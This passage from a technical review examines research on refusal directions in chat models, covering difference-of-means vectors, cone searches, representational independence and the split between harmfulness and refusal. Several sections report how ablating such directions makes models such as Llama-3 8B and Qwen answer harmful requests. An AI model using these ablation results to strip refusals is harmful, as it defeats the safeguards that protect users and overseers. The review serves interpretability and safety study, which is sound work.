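Adding (1, 1, 1) raises f by exactly 1 on every input. Increasing the malware feature alone by a large enough amount also raises f on every input, including the fraud prompts, which don't involve malware. A researcher who tried only one of these vectors could report that a single direction controls refusal, and the steering results would support that claim.

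The average outer product depends on which prompts the researcher samples and how many. It has only one eigenvalue above zero if the researcher samples only malware prompts, and a sample of ten gradients can never reveal more than ten dimensions. The score must also be smooth. A yes/no score is flat except where it jumps, so nearly all its gradients are zero, and Constantine and colleagues warn that sampled gradients may miss the true directions of such step-like functions.

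Some steering methods already compute this matrix, but for a predictor fitted to labeled activations. That predictor may not depend on the same directions as the model's behavior. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* recommends the matrix for targets that depend on more than one direction. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) describes a version that keeps only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so it returns one direction by design.

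### Thresholds and kinds of refusal

Ablating (1, 1, 1) in the example lowers f from 3 to 2 on every harmful prompt. This stops every refusal if the model refuses when f is above 2.5, but none if the threshold is 1.5. In both cases the same information remains in the activations, and f still separates harmful prompts (2) from harmless ones (0).

So an ablation can succeed completely just by lowering a signal below a threshold. The remaining signal may be large and may lie along several other directions. A failed ablation is ambiguous too. When Winninger removed the difference of means from two newer Qwen models, they kept refusing, which could have been because other directions also carried the signal or because the threshold was lower. Reporting the log-odds along with the share of refusals helps, since in the example the log-odds would fall by a third whether or not the refusals stopped.

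A refuse/comply score also counts all refusals the same, so it would not show whether the three features produced three kinds of refusal. Suppose the model's explanation for a refusal depends on which feature is largest. Adding (5, 0, 0) to a fraud prompt gives (5, 3, 0), and the model refuses the request as malware. After the same addition, it would also refuse a harmless question about cooking as malware. The score counts both replies as successes, just as it counted Gemma 7B's refusal to discuss yoga.

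### Effects through pathways the model does not use

An intervention can also produce the right behavior through a mechanism that the model never uses on its own. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) studies this problem for activation patching, which replaces an activation's projection onto a direction with the projection from another prompt.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The third unit carries x to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is dormant because it is always 0, though it would affect the output if it changed.

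Patching along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't change the third unit. If the original input is 1 and the other input is 5, the patch changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as if the patch had replaced the signal. This happens because the disconnected unit differs between the two inputs, and the patch adds part of that difference to the dormant unit, which affects the output.

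Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone. The correct answer is "Mary". They used distributed alignment search, which adjusts a direction until patching along it changes the answer as intended, to train a direction to carry the order of the names. They searched in an MLP layer, which processes each token separately. Earlier work had found that this layer contributed little to the task.

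Patching along the trained direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured in log-odds, by 46.7 percent. After the team removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore, patching reduced the preference by only 13.5 percent. Replacing the layer's whole activation slightly increased the preference. The team also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. This result is the most informative because a layer with random weights cannot have learned anything about names.

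A direction in the main activations, to which every layer adds its output, did much better. It reversed the preference in 74.8 percent of cases, and most of its effect remained after a comparable removal. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions in the main activations. Refusal vectors also come from there, so they are less likely to have this problem.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that the next weights map to zero, so even a correct explanation can fail the removal test. In the copying network, for example, the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is plainly correct. Removing the part that the output weights map to zero leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this remainder raises the output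 from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the original effect.

That figure depends on not rescaling the remainder to length one. Rescaling restores the whole effect, because the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that the original code does rescale the remainder, but wrongly add that this would make the loss even larger. The misleading direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, also keeps its whole effect with rescaling, and keeps 40 percent without it. Neither version of the test identifies the correct direction, so Wu and colleagues are right to doubt the test, at least for this network.

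Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. The 46.7 percent reduction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. A fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50 percent, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts of a model often contribute to one signal, so three effects of this size together would change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, they had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may simply return the other fact's answer.

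The two groups mostly agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 search, they also found a strong direction in the main activations and almost nothing in the MLP layer. The groups disagree about what counts as the model's own mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that the labels in the copying network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction look like the correct one. Their argument about GPT-2 depends on the reasonable assumption that its layers are separate parts with separate jobs.

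Later work has brought the positions closer. Christopher Potts worked on both the reply and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a difference of means can also work through an unused pathway. In the paper's example, a small network sorts activations into classes A and B. Adding the difference of means to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network classifies the result as A, but only because of a hidden unit that is inactive on every natural input of either class. Moving the altered activation back into the range of natural class A activations removes the effect.

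It is harder to say how often this happens in language models. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. The tasks were choosing between "he" and "she" and between "is" and "are". On the pronoun task, when the pathways pushed neurons outside their natural range, 81 to 100 percent of the successes of distributed alignment search came mostly through the planted pathways. This suggests that optimization readily finds an unused pathway when an easy one exists.

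In the unmodified models, standard interventions rarely seemed to depend on such routes. At most 0.8 percent of successes relied on neurons outside their natural range, and at most 0.2 percent did for differences of means. But the check detected at most 2.6 percent of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, compared with 80 to 94 percent of those in which individual neurons left their range. Liu and Chen didn't test refusal.

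Their distinction between claiming that a vector is sufficient to control a behavior and claiming that the model normally uses that direction to decide is still useful for refusal. The first claim can be true even if the vector acts through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, which would be incompatible with the second. Adding a vector and seeing refusals supports the first claim much better than the second.

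### Perfect detection without control

A direction that separates two groups perfectly may still fail to control the behavior. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* with Gemma 2 2B, a small chat model that often makes up answers about things that don't exist. They asked it 50 questions about invented entities, such as what the capital of Norlandia is, and 50 about real ones. From an early layer onward, a linear probe scored every invented entity higher than every real one.

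The difference of means between the groups also separated them perfectly. But adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, the opposite of the intended effect. The team computed a separate refusal direction from the model's output weights by taking the weights for words that open a refusal, such as "cannot", and subtracting those for words that open an answer, such as "The". The cosine similarity between this direction and the difference of means was −0.06. For unrelated directions in this space, it typically has a magnitude of about 0.02.

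This is a clear case of detection without control, but the experiment's design makes it less surprising. The two groups differed in whether the entity existed, and the model answered most questions in both, so the difference of means didn't contrast refusals with answers. In the 2024 refusal experiments, however, harm and refusal were correlated. EleutherAI's guarantee for the difference of means doesn't apply to Gemma's refusals either, because it applies only to weighted sums that predict the label, and the label here is whether the entity exists.

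It would also be too strong to call another direction in the study a "failed control". The team built a second detector from the output weights for confident openings and cautious ones, such as "Unfortunately". Its cosine similarity with the refusal direction was only 0.12, but adding it reduced made-up answers from about 70 to 40 percent on 100 questions about invented entities. The model refused none of 50 real questions.

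Galeone and colleagues then rotated this detector 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On new questions, refusals rose from 40 to 73 percent for obviously invented entities and from 13 to 60 percent for plausible ones, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. They compared these results only with no intervention, so the results don't show that the rotation itself helped. A smaller trial compared angles on 20 invented entities. The model refused 17 questions with the unrotated detector, 18 with the 15-degree rotation and 16 with only the part of the refusal direction perpendicular to the detector. These differences are too small to show that any of the three works better.

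The team reports that, contrary to its hopes, the cosine between a detector and a controlling direction does not predict whether a behavior can be steered. Across four models the cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20, yet Llama 3.2 1B refused all the questions about invented entities without any steering, while Gemma answered most of them. There is also no single detector to compare with, since Gemma's two detectors had a cosine similarity of only 0.11 with each other.

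Another behavior is that Gemma wraps data in a formatting marker when asked for JSON, a common data format. A direction from the output weights separated replies with the marker from those without it, and adding the same direction removed the marker from every reply. None of 100 random directions of the same length had any effect, nor did any of 10 directions built from irrelevant word pairs.

### Controls, doses and side effects

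A comparison with random directions is necessary but easy to pass. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/√2304, or 0.02, with the gradient of any score. A small push along a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.2 therefore changes the score about ten times as much as an equal push along a random direction, even though the vector is still far from the best direction. A comparison with vectors from irrelevant contrasts is harder to pass, because those vectors resemble real differences between the model's activations.

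For ablation, the random control must also remove as much of the activation as the real intervention does. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a random direction is typically only about 1/64 of the activation's length, so ablating it removes almost nothing. The component along the direction between two well-separated groups can be much larger. Winninger found that removing random directions left refusal unchanged in the larger Qwen models, but this control is weaker than it looks because it probably removed much less than the real ablation. A fairer control would subtract a random vector of the same length as the component the real ablation removes.

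Testing several strengths matters because the effect of steering need not grow steadily. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) derives the effect of adding a difference-of-means vector in a simplified language model and checks the predictions on eleven real ones. As the strength increases, the probability of the target concept as a whole rises along an S-shaped curve, but the probability of most individual words peaks and then falls. The strength at which a word peaks varies with context. Comparing two vectors at one strength can therefore favor whichever is nearer its peak.

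Measuring the effect at several strengths can also reveal a threshold. In the JSON experiment, all replies contained the formatting marker at one strength, and none did at a strength 40 percent greater. Testing only the lower strength would have suggested that the direction was useless, and testing only the higher one would have suggested that it gave complete control.

Too much steering damages the model. Gemma, for example, repeated the word "Paris" over and over when steered too strongly. A score that counts only invented answers might improve as a result. Tests of knowledge, fluency and over-refusal can catch such damage. Grant and colleagues also recommend repeating the intervention in several contexts, since a change that is harmless in one may alter the behavior in another.

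*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* notes that a vector with a positive average effect may still do nothing on some inputs and have the opposite effect on others. It also found that different kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so a vector's success doesn't show that its direction is the only one that works.

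Researchers can get around the limit set by the gradient by scoring more than one aspect of the behavior. Each score has its own gradient, so with three scores, up to three directions can matter at a single input. In the three-feature model, a researcher could use separate scores for how strongly the model treats a request as malware, as fraud and as physical harm. Pushing along the malware feature would then raise only the malware score, and the researcher could see all three dimensions even on one prompt.

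## Searching for further refusal directions by optimisation

The 2024 refusal study considered only vectors obtained by subtracting one average activation from another. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) specified what a refusal direction should do and searched activation space for vectors that do it. They found many such vectors in each model and argue that several independent mechanisms drive refusal.

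### What the search optimizes

The search starts from a random vector and changes it in small steps to reduce a penalty, which has three parts:

- Production: the model should refuse harmless requests when the vector is added.
- Removal: the model should answer harmful requests when the vector is ablated.
- Retention: ablating the vector should not change the model's predictions on harmless requests.

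For production and removal, the penalty rises as the altered model becomes less likely to write a given target text, which is a refusal for production and a harmful answer for removal. For retention, the penalty measures how far the altered model's predictions move from those of the original model. At each step, the gradient gives the change to the vector that would reduce the penalty fastest.

The team applied this to seven chat models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3 families, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A single optimized vector was about as effective as the difference of means. Ablating the optimized vector led Llama-3 8B to give harmful answers to 80.3 percent of the requests in JailbreakBench, compared with 79.7 percent for the difference of means. The results for the two vectors were within 2.3 percentage points of each other in every model.

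Ablating the optimized vector did less damage, however. Ablating the difference of means lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 8.3 points, while ablating the optimized vector lowered it by only 4.4. So the difference of means probably contains things that refusal doesn't need, as one would expect if the two groups of prompts differ in more than harmfulness.

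For Llama-3 8B, the team also varied how much weight the penalty gave to production and removal. When they trained a vector for production alone, ablating it had a success rate of only about 20 percent. Training for both raised that rate to more than 80 percent over a wide range of weights. A vector can therefore be good at causing refusals even though removing it does little to stop them.

### Cones of refusal directions

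To look for more than one dimension, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for cones. A cone here is the set of all combinations of several perpendicular vectors that use no negative multiples, since those could work against refusal. Two vectors give the quarter of a plane between them, and three give an eighth of a three-dimensional space. The search applies the same penalty to the vectors, which form the cone's edges, and to random directions inside the cone.

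The team then sampled 256 directions from each cone and ablated them one at a time. They report cones of up to five dimensions in all seven models, but the directions within a cone were not equally effective. In the Qwen2.5 models, the least effective directions became much weaker as dimensions were added, and this happened at fewer dimensions in the smaller models. The team suggests that larger models have room for more refusal directions, since an activation has 5,120 numbers in the 14-billion-parameter model and 1,536 in the smallest one. In Gemma 2 2B, the five-dimensional cone worked so much worse than the four-dimensional one that they doubt the model supports five dimensions.

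Adding the directions worked better than removing them. Even in the highest-dimensional cones, nearly all the sampled directions made the Qwen2.5 models refuse harmless requests.

The researcher chooses the number of dimensions before searching. A search for five perpendicular vectors returns five for any model, just as subtracting two averages returns one. The evidence for five dimensions therefore has to come from how well the directions work, and the paper sets no minimum success rate for accepting a cone.

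A poor success rate is also hard to interpret, because the search may have missed a better cone. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu et al., 2025) used the same kind of search for truthfulness. It measured how often ablating a direction made a model reject a true statement that it had previously accepted. For Qwen2.5 7B, the rate was 100 percent with cones of one to five dimensions. For Qwen2.5 3B, it was 98.6 percent with one dimension, 45.1 with two and 78.9 with four. Every four-dimensional cone contains two-dimensional ones, so there was almost certainly a two-dimensional cone with a higher rate than the one found.

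### What a single direction would produce

Suppose refusal in some model depends on a single direction w, and the search returns five perpendicular vectors, each with a cosine similarity of 1/√5 (about 0.447) to w. This is the highest value all five can have at once, because the squares of their cosine similarities can't add up to more than 1.

Every direction in the cone is a combination of the five vectors with non-negative coefficients, so it has a positive component along w, which is at least 0.447 for a unit vector. Adding any vector from the cone therefore strengthens the refusal signal, and a large enough multiple makes the model refuse. The gradient argument applies here too, since any push with a positive component along the gradient raises the score. A five-dimensional cone found by addition alone would thus be compatible with one-dimensional refusal.

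Ablation is a harder test. If an activation consists only of the refusal signal, s times w, its component along one of the five vectors is 0.447s, and only 0.447 of that component lies along w. Ablating that vector therefore removes 0.447² = 0.2 of the signal along w and leaves 80 percent. If the model stops refusing anyway, one direction is a less natural explanation.

However, the team tested random directions from the whole cone, and most of these are closer to w than the edges are. The table gives the signal that remains if refusal depends only on w and all the edges are equally close to w.

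| Dimensions of the cone | Cosine similarity of each edge to w | Signal left after removing one edge | Average signal left after removing a random direction in the cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 50% | 18% |
| 3 | 0.58 | 67% | 24% |
| 4 | 0.50 | 75% | 27% |
| 5 | 0.45 | 80% | 29% |

In five dimensions, ablating a random direction removes 71 percent of the signal on average, so a good average success rate under ablation is only weak evidence of five dimensions. The success rates near the edges are more informative. A single direction would reproduce much of what the team observed. The worst directions would get weaker with each added dimension, while the average would change little. Adding a direction would also work better than ablating it, since adding an edge vector has 45 percent of the effect of adding w, while ablating it has only 20 percent of the effect of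 ablating w.

Even success at the edges wouldn't be conclusive. Some prompts may produce a signal so close to the refusal threshold that losing a fifth of it is enough to prevent refusal. The losses could also multiply, because the team ablates each direction throughout the network. If later layers recompute the signal three times from what is left, losing a fifth each time, only 0.8³, or 51 percent, remains.

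A better test would use the difference between two edge vectors. In the example, both have the same component along w, so their difference is perpendicular to w, and adding or removing it would leave refusal unchanged. If the two vectors acted on separate triggers, adding their difference would strengthen one trigger and weaken the other, which should change how the model responds to some prompts. The paper's tests of cones sample only directions inside them, so they leave out these differences, which require a negative multiple of one edge vector.

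The paper offers some evidence that directions in the same cone have different effects. For each harmful prompt, the team tried several directions from Gemma 2 2B's four-dimensional cone and kept the most successful reply. They compared this with sampling the same number of replies while ablating one optimized direction. The cone did better when the number of tries was small, which they take as a sign that its directions affect complementary parts of the refusal mechanism. But directions that remove different amounts of one signal, each with its own side effects, would also produce more varied replies than repeated sampling with a single direction.

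### Representational independence

Researchers often treat perpendicular directions as independent, but this is only guaranteed at the point of ablation. If v and r are perpendicular, removing v from an activation doesn't change its projection on r. But later layers take the altered activation as input, so removing v can change the projection on r there.

The activation (4, 3) has a component of 4 along v = (1, 0) and 3 along r = (0, 1). If the next layer adds half of the first number to the second, the second number becomes 5. Ablating v before that layer changes the activation to (0, 3), so the layer adds nothing and the second number stays at 3. Ablating v therefore reduces the later component along r, even though v and r are perpendicular.

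Wollschläger and colleagues found this effect in real models. They searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference of means, then measured the cosine similarity between each direction and the activations on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either direction reduced the other's similarity to the activations in later layers. The new direction was therefore at least partly another way to influence the old one.

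They then introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer. They searched again with a penalty for such changes, requiring each new direction to be independent of the difference of means and of all the directions found before it. In practice the independence is approximate, and the penalty doesn't cover the last part of the network. Results varied between runs, so the team trained five candidates for each direction and kept the best.

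The search found several such directions, and ablating any of them stopped more refusals than ablating a random vector. Later directions tended to be weaker. In one model, the first had a success rate of roughly 36 percent, while the difference of means achieved between 53 and 80 percent across the seven models. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the independent directions together had a larger effect with each direction added. Four or more had a larger effect than the difference of means, though the gains then leveled off. Combining differences of means from several layers brought no such improvement.

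These results are good evidence that the difference of means is not the only refusal direction. Ablating an independent direction can stop a refusal even though the difference of means is still expressed about as strongly as before through most of the network.

Representationally independent directions are weaker evidence for several refusal mechanisms. Suppose earlier layers write two numbers, a and b, along separate directions in a long activation vector, and a later layer triggers a refusal when a + b is above 5. On a harmful prompt, both numbers are 3. Ablating either direction lowers the sum from 6 to 3 and stops the refusal. The two directions are representationally independent because, in a long activation, setting one number to zero barely changes the activation's cosine similarity to the other direction. But the later layer responds only to the sum, which corresponds to a single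 direction in activation space.

Two directions could be representationally independent even if the numbers a and b rose and fell together on every prompt, because representational independence compares each prompt's activations before and after an ablation.

The success of individual ablations is evidence against a and b being separate triggers that can each cause refusal alone, because removing one would leave the other in place. The results fit better with a sum in which each part is needed to reach the threshold, or with separate triggers for separate topics. In the three-feature model, for example, removing the malware feature would stop only the refusals of malware requests.

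Both explanations predict that removing more directions has a larger effect. With a single w and five edge vectors, removing the vectors one at a time leaves 80, 60, 40, 20 and then 0 percent of the signal. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by checking whether each direction affects its own kind of request.

### Shared targets and the number of directions needed

Wollschläger and colleagues optimised every direction in these searches towards the same target texts, which they generated using the difference-of-means direction. The harmful answers came from models with that direction ablated, and the refusals came from models with it added. A vector therefore scored well if it reproduced the effects of the difference-of-means direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may keep the search from capturing fully distinct mechanisms, and suggest using more varied targets or having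 a judge model score the replies instead.

This choice could make the count too high, because it rewards vectors that achieve the same result by different routes, and those routes may all pass through one mechanism. It could also make the count too low by missing vectors that cause other kinds of refusal, for which *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* reports distinct directions.

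The number of dimensions in a cone also differs from the number needed to control refusal. A five-dimensional cone contains five perpendicular directions that each work alone, but in the example with w, one direction is enough. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* measures the number needed. For Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, the study used three methods to extract subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from pairs of harmful and harmless prompts.

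One dimension was enough to cause refusals and to stop those that come from safety training, and further dimensions added little. The three methods also produced distinct directions that controlled refusal about equally well. These results are consistent with the existence of cones, since many directions can each be sufficient when they share a component along w.

Winninger reran the cone search on Qwen 2.5 7B, one of the seven original models, and on three newer Qwen 3 models. He compared the search with a method based on the average outer product of gradients. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model answered after Winninger removed one, three or five directions.

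| Model | Difference of means | Cone search (1 / 3 / 5 directions) | Gradient method (1 / 3 / 5 directions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 67 / 72 / 72 | 77 / 75 / 96 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 80 | 76 / 78 / 79 | 73 / 72 / 94 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 51 | 52 / 56 / 56 | 52 / 83 / 92 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 7 | 23 / 28 / 34 | 20 / 62 / 73 |

Going from one direction to five with the cone search raised the rate by at most 5 points in the three smaller models and by 11 points in Qwen 3 8B. The gradient method raised it far more, especially in Qwen 3 8B, where it went from 20 to 73 percent while the model's score on a broad knowledge test held up. This is the table's best evidence that stopping refusals can take more than one direction. The scores are uncertain, however, because the two models that judged the replies agreed only 84 percent of the time.

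The later directions from the gradient method also failed the production test. In Qwen 3 8B, adding the first direction caused refusals. The second caused some refusals before the model began to write nonsense, the third and fourth had little effect, and the fifth had none. Winninger doesn't know whether this reflects a mistake in the implementation or the real geometry of refusal. w may lie between the first two directions, in which case removing the first would take away only part of the signal. In any case, directions that don't cause refusal when added can't form the edges of a refusal cone.

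### Directions from the changes made by safety training

In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked instead at what safety training changes. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to handle harmful requests in various disguises, then compared its activations on the same prompts before and after training. For each layer, they fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones. They split the change that the map makes into perpendicular directions, ranked by size, and used the effective rank to count how many directions account for most of the change.

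Unlike the cone search, this method doesn't fix the number of dimensions in advance. With supervised training, in which the model learns from examples of correct output, the effective rank was 1 in the early layers, rose in the later ones and returned to 1 at the end. With preference training, in which the model learns to favor one of two replies, the rank kept rising to the last layer.

Pan and colleagues attribute the difference to the more diverse outputs that preference training produces. Judging by their appendix, a more specific reason may be that the supervised version learned only to label prompts as safe or unsafe. That task has two possible answers, so it needs only one dimension at the end.

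The effective rank also describes the fitted map more than how the activations move. It fully counts a direction that the map changes strongly, even if few prompts have a component along it, and it excludes any shift shared by all prompts.

The largest direction predicted refusal about as well as a probe in the later layers, and removing it stopped the trained model from refusing. Several smaller directions responded to the disguises instead of the harmful content. One was associated with hypothetical scenarios and weakened the largest direction, while another was associated with role-play and strengthened it. When one smaller direction was removed, the model stopped refusing one type of disguised request but still refused the others. This selective effect is better evidence for a separate function than anything in the cone experiments, although it concerns a single direction.

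The team also suggests that a probe's direction combines many of these directions. Of the 100 largest, the best one predicted refusal about as well as the probe, but all 100 had a cosine similarity near zero with the probe's direction. These low values are compatible with the suggestion, because an equal mixture of 100 perpendicular directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.1 with each. But unrelated directions would also have low values, typically about 0.02 in this model, and picking the best of 100 makes a high prediction score more likely by chance.

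The number of directions partly reflects the training data, because the team chose several kinds of disguise and the model learned to recognize them. The team expects more varied data to produce a higher effective rank. Their method can also miss features the model had before safety training, such as recognition of toxic content, since that training may leave them unchanged. The directions they found therefore show what safety training added, and might not include a harmfulness direction like the one Arditi and colleagues observed in base models.

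## Separating refusal from harmfulness and comparing kinds of refusal

Chat models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. When a contrast set compares refused harmful requests with answered harmless ones, the two groups differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model is about to refuse. The difference of means could reflect either or both.

To separate them, researchers also need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless requests that it refuses. Suppose harm adds a vector h to the activation, and an upcoming refusal adds a vector r. Measured from the answered harmless requests, the four groups then have these average activations:

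| | Answered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | r |
| Harmful | h | h + r |

The usual contrast gives h + r. Comparing cells within a row isolates r, and comparing cells within a column isolates h. If h and r are perpendicular and equally long, the usual direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so it would look like a fairly good measure of both.

### Judging harm and declining

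Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected all four groups for chat models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 families. They read the activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At each position, they checked whether the two unusual groups were closer to the refused harmful requests or to the answered harmless ones.

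*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that activations at the end of the instruction grouped by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model answered were closer to refused harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to answered harmless ones. At the end of the input, activations grouped instead by whether the model went on to refuse. The paper also tested neighboring positions, and only the end of the instruction showed the harm pattern in all three models.

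The team then computed a difference of means at each position and called the first a harmfulness direction and the second a refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues report in their slides that the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. This is weak evidence on its own that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because a model may store the same information along different directions at different positions. Harm is also difficult to measure at the end of the instruction, since the token there varies from prompt to prompt. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), that final token explained the prompts' projections on a harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs.

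Steering with either direction made the models refuse harmless requests, so a refuse/comply score could not tell the two apart. Zhao and colleagues therefore devised a test in which recognizing harm and refusing call for different words. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm, and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. These were the typical answers:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
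|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Certainly (when added) | No (when added) |
| Harmful | Certainly | No (when subtracted) | No (when added) |

The harmfulness direction gives the more informative result. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the same requests could cause harm. A vector that only made refusal words more likely would not produce both responses.

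The refusal direction is harder to interpret. On harmless requests the answer stayed at "No", which would also happen if the direction had no effect. On harmful requests it changed to "No", which would literally mean that the model now considered the request harmless. Zhao and colleagues instead think the direction triggers words that express refusal, without changing the model's judgment of harm. In a comment under *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers confirmed that the "refusal rate" plotted for this test is the share of "No" answers, but these aren't refusals in the ordinary sense because "No" answers the question. The test is good evidence that the harmfulness direction isn't just another refusal direction, but much weaker evidence about what the refusal direction represents.

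Two directions are compatible with the bottleneck that Arditi and colleagues proposed in 2024. The model could first classify a request as harmful, and a single direction could then determine whether it refuses. The classification, rather than the refusal, may take several dimensions, since the team that found the two directions also found that harmfulness directions varied more across risk categories than refusal directions did.

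The harm signal seems to contain information that the model's behavior doesn't reveal. Zhao and colleagues used it to classify requests that had used persuasion to get past Qwen2's refusals, and it was right 75 percent of the time. Llama Guard 3 8B, a model trained to detect unsafe content, was right 17.8 percent of the time.

A direction can also pick up phrasing. A small 2026 test on nine models used 80 sentences that crossed dangerous and safe topics with commands and statements. Whether a sentence was a command affected its projection onto the direction far more than whether its topic was dangerous. However, the direction came from stock phrases such as "I can't" and "Of course", not from requests, and the test only measured projections. In addition, changing the topic replaced only a word or two, while turning a command into a statement rewrote most of the sentence, so the second change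 was likely to have a larger effect on activations averaged over all the tokens. But phrasing can't fully explain why harmful and harmless requests separate. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) matched the two for sentence structure and length and found that linear probes still told them apart well.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a user asks about an attachment that isn't there or asks a text-only model to draw something. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, using prompts from four published collections. Seven kinds concern safety and content, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other four involve requests that are incomplete, have no determinate answer, exceed the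 model's abilities, or treat the model as a person.

For each of the 11 kinds of refusal, the team computed the difference of means between 32 prompts that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones, in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The label "over-refusal" for one kind is misleading, because its 32 prompts are requests that a model should refuse. They come from the unsafe half of XSTest, which pairs unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

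The team compared the directions with each other in Gemma and describes the typical cosine similarity as 0.4 to 0.6. Only 18 of the 55 pairs actually fall in that range. The lowest value is −0.06 and the highest 0.92. Averaging the published values by group gives a clearer picture (own calculation):

| Pairs of directions | Average cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Both from the seven safety and content kinds | 0.71 |
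| Both from the four other kinds | 0.64 |
| One from each group | 0.42 |
| All 55 pairs | 0.55 |

#### Whether noise explains the differences

An average over 32 prompts contains sampling noise, which makes directions look less similar than they are. To measure this effect, the team repeatedly sampled 32 prompts of the same kind and computed a direction from each sample. The average similarity between these directions was between 0.97 and 0.99, depending on the kind of prompt.

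Psychologists face the same problem when they correlate two imperfect tests. Charles Spearman, who proposed the general factor of intelligence, published a solution in 1904, now called the correction for attenuation. It carries over to directions. Suppose an estimated direction is the true vector u plus a noise vector e. In thousands of dimensions, independent noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to each other and to u, so two estimates of the same direction have a cosine similarity of about

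a = |u|² / (|u|² + |e|²).

The true vector therefore makes up √a of the estimate's length. When two different directions have repeat similarities a and b, noise multiplies their true similarity by √a × √b, and dividing by this factor undoes the damage:

true similarity ≈ observed similarity / √(a × b).

With an observed similarity of 0.5 and repeat similarities of 0.98, the corrected value is 0.5 / 0.98, or about 0.51, so sampling noise explains almost none of the gap between 0.5 and 1. The repeat similarities are a little too high for two of the kinds because each has only 50 prompts, so any two samples of 32 share at least 14. But help with crimes, which has 190 prompts and therefore less overlap between samples, still has a repeat similarity of 0.99.

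The correction only accounts for random variation from sampling within one collection. When the team built the contrast between refused harmful and answered harmless requests from two different sources, the similarity was only about 0.70, and the general safety directions from two of the collections had a similarity of 0.66. If 0.68 is the right repeat similarity, correcting an observed similarity of 0.5 gives 0.74 (own calculation). Test designers similarly treat a second sample of the same questions as a more lenient check than a different test of the same ability.

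Still, differences between the collections can't explain the two groups. The safety requests come from CoCoNot, a collection about non-compliance, but they are more similar to the four kinds from another collection, SorryBench (0.81 to 0.89), than to the other kinds from CoCoNot (0.55 to 0.72).

#### What a similarity of 0.5 can mean

Ten of the 11 directions are computed with the same pool of harmless prompts, and this alone makes them similar. Suppose the average activation is (1, 0, 0) for incomplete requests, (0, 1, 0) for hate speech and (0, 0, 1) for harmless requests. These averages are equally far apart and have no nonzero component in common. Subtracting the harmless average from the other two gives (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 because both contain the same −1, representing the absence of whatever marks the harmless prompts.

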